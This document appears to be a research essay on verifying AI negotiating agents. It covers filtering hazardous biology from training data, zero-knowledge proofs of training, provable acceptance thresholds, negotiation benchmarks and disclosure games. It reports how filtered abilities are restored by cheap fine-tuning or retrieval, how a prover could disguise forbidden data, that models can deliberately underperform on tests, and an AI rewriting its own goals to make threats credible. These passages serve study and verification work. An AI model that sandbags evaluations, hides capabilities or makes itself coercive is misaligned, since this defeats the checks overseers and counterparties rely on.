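In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology that could be used to cause harm. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored at about chance on the removed subject in a test that judged each possible answer separately. They also resisted further training on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while safeguards added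 after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is still only about 0.06 percent of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Suitable text may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues say that the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

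Finer filtering of training data weakens the targeted ability more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th.

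Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by adding one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles their 1.03-billion-weight model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it |
| --- | --- |
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
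| The same, plus "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and training against the subject | 2.09 million |

The best method is twenty times as resistant as plain filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues reported, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well much smaller models predicted text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. The most resistant model had seen the forbidden documents during training, so a requirement to prove their absence would have excluded it.

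Filtered-out abilities may be harder to restore in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins and then undid the filtering. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. From 150 million to 3 billion weights, the cost grew faster than the size of the model but more slowly than its square. For a model with 400 billion weights, the cost would be about $10,000 if it grew in proportion to size and about $1 million if it grew with the square of size. These estimates are very rough because they extend results on protein models far beyond the sizes tested. A would still pay either sum if a successful attack were worth more.

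### Why absence from the data is not inability

Data filters miss some of what they are meant to remove, and a model can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

A model can also acquire part of an ability by training on related subjects. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines a genome model whose developers had left out one class of viruses. After less than an hour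 of further training on one chip, the model handled unseen species as well as familiar material if it had trained on their close relatives. The effect was weak or absent with more distant relatives. Filtering may therefore work best for knowledge that has few closely related subjects.

A model can also receive information while it is working, and an agent with a search tool can look up what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Combining such passages with further training defeated every defence the researchers tried.

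These results concern factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies. The ability to attack a network probably depends on programming and problem-solving skills as well as knowledge of particular flaws. Filtering out everything that contributes to this ability could ruin the model for ordinary work.

### Proving what a model learned from

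Like any claim about training history, a proof of absence has to cover the training itself. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The prover commits to a dataset and a model, and shows that the agreed training procedure turns one into the other. For A's claim, the statement would be:

> There are data $D$, weights $W$ and random numbers such that $D$ and $W$ match their commitments, the agreed training procedure turns $D$ into $W$, and the agreed filter finds nothing forbidden in $D$.

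The procedure would have to start from weights that a public random source determines. Otherwise A could start with a model that already knows the subject and train it a little on clean data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system with two stages. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the weights or the data, with a proof that the result is correct. B could ask how many training documents mention a certain technique, even if nobody had thought of that question during training.

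Proofs of training work only at a small scale so far. Kaizen, a system for proving neural network training, takes about 15 minutes per training step of VGG-11, an older image network, according to Liang and colleagues. The protein models took 150,000 steps, which would take more than four years to prove at that rate, and each step of a large language model involves far more arithmetic. Liang and colleagues think a full proof would take too much computation for language models, so their own system proves a test score but not the link to the training data. Anthropic's FlashProve has a 72-fold overhead for ordinary use. Even if proving training had an overhead that low, A would have to pay for the equivalent of 72 more training runs.

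A proof that needed less computation would still let A write the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on proofs of training assumes authenticated data, so its guarantees don't cover a prover that can forge or freely choose its dataset. A could include the forbidden material in a disguised form that the filter doesn't recognise. One remedy would be for A to start from a public collection of text and prove that it only removed documents. But A then couldn't use private data, which may be a large part of what makes its model good.

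### What each limit is worth to B

An enforced cap on total computation would give B the most assurance about the agent's limits. It applies to the whole agent, including abilities that A has hidden. If B knows how much computation an attack needs, the cap gives a true upper bound on the agent's ability to carry it out. Otherwise, it still limits how long the agent can search and how often it can try. But to enforce the cap, B has to watch or control A's machines.

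Filtered training data comes next, because it makes an ability more expensive to restore but doesn't rule it out. B can compare the cost of restoring the ability with what A would gain from an attack. For the models tested so far, the computing usually costs too little to deter a company or a state, so the protection depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to find. B might accept this protection for a rare technical subject, but is unlikely to accept it for general hacking skill.

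The limit on what the model can answer in one forward pass is the easiest to prove but the least useful in bargaining. A can remove it by letting the model write more tokens, which takes very little extra compute and no change to the weights.

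## Proving a walk-away point

A model's layers, computing budget and training data limit what it can do, but they don't determine the least A's agent would accept. Whether an agent is strong or weak, it may accept almost any offer or refuse nearly all of them. So to prove a walk-away point, A has to prove something about its agent's choices.

### A threshold between 37 and 38

Suppose again that A and B are dividing a prize worth 100. Offers are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each is the share that A would get. The context, $c$, is everything A's agent reads apart from the offer, including its instructions and the conversation so far. Write $a(c,x) = 1$ if the agent accepts offer $x$ in context $c$, and $a(c,x) = 0$ if it rejects it. The agent's walk-away point in that context is $r$ if, for every offer $x$,

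$$a(c,x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < r \\ 1 & \text{if } x \ge r \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is 38, A can prove it with 101 runs, one for each offer from 0 to 100. The runs must show that the agent rejects every offer from 0 to 37 and accepts every offer from 38 to 100. This is a point claim. Proving 101 one-token answers to prompts of 1,024 tokens would take about 16 minutes at the speed of Anthropic's FlashProve prototype.

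B would then know the lower end of the bargaining range and might offer exactly 38. A can avoid this by proving only the 38 rejections. B then learns that 37 is too little, but not whether the agent would accept 38 or hold out for 60.

The predicate must also define what counts as accepting, because a reply like "I could probably live with 38" is ambiguous. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had to use a second language model to judge after each round whether the buyer had agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that some apparent failures to agree in free conversation were errors by the program that checked for agreements. Requiring the agent to answer with one of two fixed tokens avoids the problem.

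### Two runs instead of 101

If the agent never switches from accepting to rejecting as the offer rises, two runs are enough. It rejects 37, so it also rejects everything below 37. It accepts 38, so it also accepts everything above 38. This property is called monotonicity:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; a(c,x) \le a(c,x')$$

A language model that accepts one offer won't necessarily accept a better one, so this needs a proof even though it may seem obvious. A model could accept 50 because an even split looks fair and then refuse 51. Zhu and colleagues saw some buyers make an equally basic mistake by paying more than the list price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it.

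A can get monotonicity by design. Take a small network that computes a score from the offer $x$ and accepts if the score is at least 12:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 30) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 36)$$

An offer of 37 scores 7 + 2 = 9, and an offer of 38 scores 8 + 4 = 12. The score never falls as $x$ rises, because ReLU never falls as its input rises and both terms have positive weights. The same argument works for a network of any size if no weight on any path from the offer to the score is negative, so a verifier only has to check the signs of those weights.

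Alternatively, A can train an ordinary network and verify it afterwards. The verifier joins two copies of the network, feeds them the same context and two different offers, and checks that the higher offer never does worse. This check is coNP-complete in general, but Wurm shows that it is no harder than checking the robustness claims that existing verification programs handle, so those programs can do it. Regulators already impose such rules in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Wurm considers it reasonable to avoid the full check by using a design that is monotone by construction or training that repeatedly finds and repairs violations.

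Monotonicity saves little work in a single context, since checking it by trial takes the same 101 runs as trying every offer. It is useful when one proof covers many contexts. Suppose a small network reads the offer and two other whole numbers from 0 to 100, such as the time left and the cost of delay. Those two numbers can form 10,201 contexts. Trying every offer in each context takes about 1.03 million runs, but with monotonicity two runs per context are enough, or 20,402 in total.

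### When the conversation can vary

A threshold in one context is not yet a walk-away point in the ordinary sense. An agent may refuse 45 in the first round because it might get more later, and accept 45 in the last. The worst offer it would ever accept is the lowest threshold in any context it could meet. To show that this is at least 38, A has to prove

$$\forall c \in C \;\; \forall x < 38: \quad a(c,x) = 0$$

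where $C$ is the set of possible contexts. If the conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ possible histories, a number with about 4,700 digits. Nobody can run the model on all of them, bound propagation is far too loose for a large language model, and random samples can miss wording that B finds by searching.

The weights determine the agent's answer to every offer in every context, and therefore its walk-away point in each context where it has one. This point is a function of the context, $r(c)$, and training doesn't guarantee that it stays the same from one conversation to the next.

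Models seem to have default limits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. According to studies that Albayaydh and Zhao review, language models reject low offers, as people do, unless they are told to act as purely rational maximisers. How closely they resemble people varies with the model and the prompt. The refusal thus comes from training, but one sentence in the prompt can remove it without changing the weights.

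### How firmly language models hold a limit

If A writes a limit into the instructions, recent models usually keep to it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 13 models a price limit and otherwise let them bargain freely. The opponent was a program that had its own hidden limit and followed fixed rules, so differences in the results came from the models.

Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, and the share with a serious violation ranged from 0 to 2.06 percent. Seven models had none. The count includes invalid moves and prices outside the public range, so breaches of the model's own limit may be rarer. In the 600 negotiations where no price could suit both sides, twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

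Earlier models were less reliable. The nine that Zhu and colleagues tested exceeded their budget as buyers at rates of 0.36 to 11.76 percent, and sold below cost at rates of 0.31 to 7.91 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes sold below cost, but only when the buyer's budget was below that cost. The two studies used different tasks, so the improvement may be smaller than the difference in rates.

Even the best of these results comes from a sample, so it doesn't prove that the agent will never violate its walk-away point. Finding no violations in 1,800 negotiations shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.17 percent against opponents like the ones in the test. The claim that the agent never violates its walk-away point would still be false if an opponent could persuade it to accept 37 in even one conversation.

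The terms that models accept within their limits vary much more. Buyers with large budgets tended to take the first price they could afford, and got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with small budgets did. In *TERMS-Bench*, all 13 models got a smaller share of the available gain when the opponent's messages gave clues to its attitude than when they didn't, although the clues should have helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. The effect was weaker in a version with real product prices.

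A tough bargaining style is also a poor guide to whether a model will keep to its limit. GLM-5.1 bargained hard but sometimes went beyond its own limit when no deal was possible, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. Each model's style stayed much the same against different kinds of opponent, so style seems to depend partly on the weights.

Even the language of the conversation can matter. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over the same 12 items in English and in Korean, with the same private target prices. They told some buyers to concede readily (cooperative) and others slowly (headstrong), and gave the rest no such instruction.

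| Buyer's instructions | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Opening offers were almost the same in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded more later. When the buyer had no special instructions and the seller was in no hurry, 32 of 36 English negotiations ended without a deal. In 28 of these, the buyer walked away after treating its target as a hard limit. When the English-speaking buyer was cooperative and the seller was in no hurry, all 36 negotiations ended in a deal, and the average price was 94 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's.

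Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions along with the conversation, so the Korean wording may have been weaker or stronger than the English. A second model showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with a margin of error that reached zero. But if A has proved its agent's threshold only in English, B can write in Korean to use the effect without knowing its cause.

Emotional instructions can have large effects too. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to five models that bargained over 350 products. Angry buyers reached a deal 0.39 percent of the time and happy ones 28.91 percent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which people submitted prompts for AI negotiators. It found that warmth in the prompt was associated with better results, while dominance was mainly associated with getting more out of the deals an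 agent made.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests the opposite. For a week, Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees, some of whom had asked for hard bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions. The choice of model had a clearer effect. The stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of tone.

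These findings are compatible if instructions work mainly through what they tell the agent about prices and concessions. Telling an agent to "concede readily" changes the price it will take, while telling it to "be aggressive" may change little except its manner. A therefore has the best chance of proving its agent's limit if it gave the agent that limit as a number. If the agent has to work out its own limit, that limit depends on too many details of the context.

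### Reading a limit from preferences

A might try to avoid the problem by showing which outcomes its model prefers, whatever the conversation. The usual method asks the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then finds a number for each outcome, its utility, that best explains the choices. One common formula for the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

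If one of the outcomes is a fight, the walk-away point is the smallest share whose utility is at least that of fighting.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that large language models have coherent preferences and internal representations of utility, and that these go beyond repeating biases in the training data. If so, a limit might exist in the weights as more than a list of answers, and A could read it from the model's internal activity as well as from its choices. The calculation is also easy to state as a predicate, so once both sides have fixed the questions and the formula, A can prove the resulting number in zero knowledge.

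The walk-away point may not predict what the agent does in a real bargain. Suppose each extra unit of the prize adds 0.1 to the model's utility. When the offer is five units above the walk-away point, the formula still gives a 38 percent chance that the model fights. If a change of wording adds 1 to the utility of fighting, the walk-away point moves by 10 units. The deal rates in English and Korean suggest that changes in wording can have effects of this size.

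The result may also depend on the method. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which bidding one's exact value is always the best strategy. In 30 trials per model, one model did this every time and another only once, though its other bids were close. Inferring values from bids would therefore have been exactly right for the first model but slightly wrong for the second in almost every trial. The researchers could check the bids against the true values because they had assigned those values. Nobody has a similar record of a model's own preferences, so if choices and internal activity gave different limits, B would have no obvious way to decide between them.

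Even a correct internal representation might not control the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities of their opponent's hidden characteristics at every round. This closed only 1 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the best possible play and made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. The experiment concerned beliefs about the opponent, but a model could fail to act on its preferences in the same way. Evidence about preferences may still help B roughly estimate the walk-away point, but it has a wide specification gap as a proof.

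### Making the limit provable

The most direct solution is to prove the acceptance rule for one deal only. A and B can agree that the talks will end with a single offer from B, and that A's agent will decide on it in a fresh run that reads only fixed instructions and the offer. There is then only one context, so 101 runs cover every case, and nothing B wrote earlier can affect the decision. But the agent also can't use anything it learned during the talks, such as a good reason to settle for less, and A must repeat the proof for every new deal.

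A second solution hands the decision to a small committed program:

> Accept if and only if the offer is at least $r$.

A can publish this program and keep $r$ secret behind a commitment. B can see that acceptance is monotone, and A can prove a statement such as "$r$ is at least 30" in zero knowledge without involving a language model. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also favours readable programs, because other agents cannot understand a neural network's weights. Its method uses language models to interpret an opponent's code, which works only approximately, but a one-line rule needs no interpreter.

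Parts of this approach already exist. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which each offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it lies within the sender's private price limits. The proof takes about 80 milliseconds on a fast device. Before negotiating, the two agents also run an encrypted test that reveals only whether their acceptable ranges overlap, which takes about 120 milliseconds.

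But each side enters its own limit. Suppose A would settle for as little as 38 and B would concede up to 50. If A enters 55, hoping for a better deal, the test shows no overlap and the talks end, although any division from 38 to 50 would have suited both. If the sides can repeat the test with new numbers, A can find B's exact limit in seven attempts by halving the range each time. So B should insist that each side commit to one number, though even then A has a reason to exaggerate.

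A fixed number may be too rigid for a complicated deal. A can let the language model choose a threshold $g(c)$ from the conversation and have the program enforce a floor:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if and only if } x \ge \max(g(c),\, 38)$$

The threshold can't fall below 38 whatever B writes, because the floor holds for any value of $g(c)$. B can verify this by reading the program, without checking the huge number of possible histories. A gives up the other half of the definition, since the model may demand 60 in some conversations, but a side that wants to look tough cares mainly about the floor. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly propose having a small program check each agent's messages against the rules before the other side sees them. In tests with two models, this made the outcomes less variable.

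A third solution is to train the model itself to have a clear threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion weights by trial and error. If the buyer's limit is $L$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{L - P}{|L - C|}$$

With a limit of 50, a cost of 30 and a price of 35, the reward is 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the limit earns −1.

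At first the buyer opened close to its limit. In the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open very low, which then led to deadlocks. Later it learned to concede and persuade, and it captured more of the gain than models over ten times its size. Its skill carried over to hostile sellers and to stronger ones it had not met in training.

This shows that training can change how hard a model bargains and can penalize breaches of its limit. It doesn't prove that the trained model never breaches the limit, because the model still takes free text as input. A could add monotonicity to the training objective, but would still have to verify the trained network, which is practical only for small ones. For now, the committed program with a floor seems the best of these options, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the language model's behaviour. Training still helps the model bargain well above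 the floor.

### Manufactured resolve

The developer picks the limit $L$ in that training. Someone who would pay 50 can train a buyer that won't go above 40, and a seller can train an agent that holds out for more than the seller would accept. A can therefore build a stubborn agent specifically to prove to the other party that the agent is stubborn.

Suppose a fight would leave A with 38 and B with 25 on average, so any share for A from 38 to 75 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. If B knew this and could make one final offer, it would offer 38. Now suppose A instead sends an agent and proves that it rejects everything below 70. If B believes that the agent's decision is final, its best choice is to offer 70 and keep 30, because a fight would leave it with only 25. A therefore gets 32 more by changing the threshold in its own software.

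B can do the same with an agent that never concedes more than 45. If each side prepares its agent before seeing the other's proof, A's agent demands at least 70, B's concedes at most 45, and they fight. The fight leaves them with 63 between them instead of 100, even though both proofs were true and neither side was wrong about the other's agent.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a more radical version, in which an AI changes its own goals to bargain better. If an AI threatens to punish someone for refusing to cooperate, but carrying out the threat would do the AI more harm than good, the threat isn't credible and fails. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that breaking its word would be very bad by its new goals, the threat works, and the AI does better even by its original goals. In another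 example, an AI makes itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody gains by trying to blackmail it.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI would want to do this:

- It expects to do better by its old goals.
- It cares how others will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goals.

A proof about weights would help to meet the last condition. If nobody can check an agent's limits, having firm ones gains it nothing beyond what it could get by bluffing. Better proofs would therefore let bargainers reveal resolve they already have, and would also give them a stronger reason to manufacture it.

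If A's agent will reject 69 and nobody can overrule it, B should treat 70 as A's limit, regardless of how the agent came to be that way. But this assumes that A's owner can't intervene. After the agent rejects 60, the owner faces a fight worth 38 and would do better to replace the agent with one that accepts 60. The weight commitment doesn't prevent this, since it fixes only which file the proof is about.

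A refusal is harder to make binding than a promise. If A promises to pay B, B will insist on the payment, but if A's agent has committed never to accept 60 and A's owner then accepts it, B has no reason to complain. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that propose actions and are bound by the joint plan only if all of them agree to it. That can help both sides keep a bargain, but B is unlikely to agree to a plan that binds A to refuse B's offers.

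A could instead leave a deposit with a neutral third party and lose it if it ever settles for less than 70. With a deposit of 20, A's owner would get only 40 from a deal at 60, which is still better than the 38 it expects from fighting. With a deposit of 32, every deal below 70 leaves the owner with less than 38, so the refusal is now in the owner's own interest. More generally, if it costs the owner $k$ to overrule or replace the agent, the lowest offer the owner would really accept is

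$$\min(70,\; 38 + k)$$

B can't calculate this from the proof, because it knows that the agent's threshold is 70 but doesn't know the 38 or $k$. An owner whose limit really is 70 would produce the same proof as one who would have taken 38. The training record could show how A made the agent stubborn, but not what A's owner would have accepted. B should refuse 70 and wait for a new agent if $k$ is small, but refusing leads to a fight if $k$ is large.

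## How bargaining changes when only some facts can be proved

B can learn from a missing proof as well as from a proof. If B knows that a strong A could prove its strength, B will wonder why A hasn't. This pressure can make bargainers disclose facts voluntarily, but it depends on which facts they can prove and how they want to look.

### Three agents that want to look strong

Suppose A's strength, meaning its chance of winning a fight with B, is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A knows which, and B thinks all three are equally likely. Assume A wants to look as strong as possible and can prove any true claim of the form "my strength is at least x" without losing anything by doing so.

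If no A ever proved anything, B would assume the average, 0.5. That can't last:

1. An A with strength 0.7 does better by proving "at least 0.7".
2. A silent A must then have strength 0.3 or 0.5, so B assumes 0.4. An A with strength 0.5 now does better by proving "at least 0.5".
3. Only an A with strength 0.3 stays silent, so B takes silence to mean 0.3.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this process, called unravelling, in 1981. In their models, the informed side can withhold facts but cannot lie, and the other side draws conclusions from what is withheld (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024, *From Design to Disclosure*).

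B learns A's exact strength even though A proves only lower bounds. B infers the upper bound because A would have proved greater strength if it could.

### The same agents trying to look harmless

Now suppose that A wants to look weak, perhaps because B is deciding whether to let A's agent work inside its network. A can still prove only claims of the form "at least x". An A with strength 0.3 can prove "at least 0.3", but so can the other two. An A with strength 0.7 could prove "at least 0.7", but has no reason to. They all stay silent, and B assumes each has strength 0.5.

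| A's true strength | B's estimate if A wants to look strong | B's estimate if A wants to look harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If B admits only agents whose expected strength is below 0.45, it turns all three away, including the one with strength 0.3, which it would have admitted had it known that agent's strength. If A could also prove "at most x", unravelling would start with the weakest A, which would prove "at most 0.3". The next would prove "at most 0.5", and B would infer that an A that stayed silent had strength 0.7.

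Proofs about AI models are lopsided in this way because a model can deliberately do worse on a test than it is able to, but not better. The shortage of upper bounds on capability therefore hurts A more when it wants to reassure B than when it wants to impress B.

Even a rough upper bound can help. Suppose A can prove only that its strength is at most 0.6, for instance through an enforced cap on its computing. An A with strength 0.3 or 0.5 would prove this, and B would estimate A's strength at 0.4 and admit A. An A with strength 0.7 couldn't prove it.

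### When a claim identifies the one who makes it

Economists call this problem partial provability. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis 2006) extends an earlier result which assumed that the informed side can prove everything relevant and also prove that it is withholding nothing. A harmless A lacks the second kind of proof, because it would have to show that no better performance is hidden in its weights.

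When A makes a claim, B can look among the types of A that could truthfully make it for a worst case, meaning a type that none of the others would want to pass for. If B always assumes this worst case, no type gains by being vague. Full disclosure then requires that every type can make some claim for which it is itself the worst case. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, prove for a broad class of games that full disclosure is possible exactly when the available evidence lets every type do this.

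The claim "at least 0.5" is true of two types, 0.5 and 0.7. If A wants to look strong, the worst case for A is 0.5, so the claim identifies the 0.5 type. If A wants to look harmless, the worst case is 0.7, and no claim identifies the 0.5 type.

These results assume that A already knows its own strength. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which a side that secretly chooses what to learn will reveal everything it has learned, even when only some facts can be proved. This may not reassure B much, since an A that wants to look harmless could avoid finding out how capable its model is.

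### A strong side that refuses inspection

Unravelling can fail even when A wants to look strong. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, inspectors who come to measure a country's strength also discover its weak point. Let A be that country, with B making one final offer as in the earlier bargain. An earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows that B makes the low offer if its probability $q$ that A is strong satisfies

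$$q < \frac{p_S - p_W}{p_S - p_W + c_A + c_B}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the strong and the weak A's chances of winning. The earlier numbers give the same limit as before, about 0.62. B puts the chance at only 0.25, so it offers 40, and a strong A fights for an expected 80.

Now suppose A would lose 5 from a sneak attack on its weak point. If a strong A lets the inspectors in, B offers 80 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves A with 75, so a strong A would rather fight. Since A refuses inspection whether it is strong or weak, B can't treat refusal as a sign of weakness. B keeps offering 40, and there is a war whenever A is strong.

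### Disclosure that depends on the other side's program

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. A's program reveals everything if and only if B's program commits to giving A a share equal to A's chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong A then gets 90 instead of 80, and B gets 10 instead of the −5 it expects from fighting a strong A.

The problem is circular because each program waits for the other's decision before making its own. Their theorem avoids this by having each side submit a device that checks which device the other side submitted. If the other side submitted the agreed device, the first side's device discloses its side's secrets and carries out the deal. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to the other side and punishes that side.

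They prove that, with such devices, an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each side at least what it could secure if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. (Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.) This includes every outcome without waste that meets the minimum. An older theorem by Françoise Forges, for devices that couldn't disclose anything, also required that nobody could gain by lying. Verified disclosure removes that requirement, which would rule out this deal because a weak A would claim to be strong.

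The theorem shows that peace is possible, but not that both sides would choose these terms over the present situation. The table compares the conditional deal to disclosing nothing and to proving strength while keeping the weak point hidden.

| Arrangement | Weak A gets | Strong A gets | B gets on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 40 | 80, by fighting | 43.75 |
| Proof of strength alone | 40 | 80 | 50 |
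| Conditional deal | 50 | 90 | 40 |

B does worse under the conditional deal than with no disclosure, because it now pays a weak A 50 instead of 40. The deal is still an equilibrium because if B submitted anything else, A's device would start a war with certainty, and war is worth only 25 to B on average. Terms of 40 for a weak A and 90 for a strong one would give B 47.5 on average and leave nobody worse off than without disclosure.

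Requiring an exact match is also fragile, since two companies are unlikely to write identical devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would disclose and cooperate too. To stop the two programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the highest possible payoff is $\bar u$, a side can gain at most

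$$\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

by deviating. With a highest payoff of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2. But the simulations are certain to stop only once outright cooperation comes up at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it takes about 110 levels, but the possible gain from deviating rises to 23. Each level would involve running a large model at least once, so this looks impractical for today's agents without a shortcut.

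A also has to show B a program without revealing its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box in which copies of the two agents inspect each other and report only what the devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They note that this needs no mediator, but both sides would still have to trust the box, and each would need evidence that the program it inspected controls the other's behaviour.

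### Would a proof of strength have been enough?

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if the country in this example could reveal its chance of winning without revealing its weak point, ordinary unravelling would prevent the war. They introduced conditional disclosure partly because an AI system might be unable to separate the two. A zero-knowledge proof can show the chance of winning without revealing the weak point, even if the two are entangled in the network, so it removes much of the need for conditional disclosure.

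Agent A's chance of winning isn't a property of its weights, so A would have to prove it with a test that weak agents rarely pass.

A also needs a reason to prove its strength. In the table, a strong A gets 80 whether it fights or proves its strength, and B keeps the whole 25 that peace saves. If giving the proof lowers A's payoff even slightly, A will prefer to fight. B can solve this by committing in advance to offer, say, 85 to any A that proves it is strong. B then keeps 15 instead of expecting −5. B only has to make this promise credible, which requires much less than the full set of conditional devices.

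The choice of tests must not reveal A's weak point either. If A offers proofs about attacking networks and none about defending them, B can guess where to attack. A and B could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests before A knows its results.

Sometimes a party cannot prove its strength without revealing a secret, whichever claim it chooses to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a village at the foot of a mountain, with its warriors camped somewhere above. Warriors who camp higher up are stronger. In a war, enemy paratroopers try to land near the warriors, but the village wants them to land as far from itself as possible. The village can prove any true claim about the camp. If the warriors are strong, the village reveals their location, since they are far away. If they are weak, revealing the camp would bring the paratroopers down near the village, so it stays silent. With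 the costs in the example, villages with a strength below about 0.38 stay silent. These make up about 62 percent of the possible cases, and all of them lead to a war that conditional disclosure could prevent.

### Silence that might be innocent

B can treat silence as weakness only if it is sure that A could have proved its strength. Ronald Dye analysed doubt on this point in 1985. Suppose, in the three-type example, that A wants to look strong but has a working proof system only with probability $m$, and B can't tell whether it has one. The silent A's are then all those with strength 0.3, plus those with strength 0.5 or 0.7 that lack the system. Their average strength is

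$$\frac{0.3 + (1-m)(0.5 + 0.7)}{1 + 2(1-m)}$$

If half of them have the system, B judges a silent A at 0.45, and if 90 percent have it, B judges a silent A at 0.35. A weak A can therefore pass as one that has no means of proof, and a strong A without a proof system does worse as such systems become more common. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this kind of failure requires both that B is unsure how much evidence A has and that A can't prove its lack of evidence.

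This doubt is reasonable for AI agents today. An A whose strength is long tasks with many tools may be unable to prove it, because existing proof systems handle short answers much better. Published provers that anyone can run should reduce the doubt for simple tests.

### The cost of a proof

Suppose instead that everyone can prove their strength, but that doing so costs A as much as looking 0.15 weaker. An A with strength 0.7 still proves it, since 0.55 is better than the 0.5 it would get if everyone stayed silent. For an A with strength 0.5, the proof is worth 0.35, and the best choice depends on what B expects:

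- If B takes silence to mean 0.3, A proves its strength.
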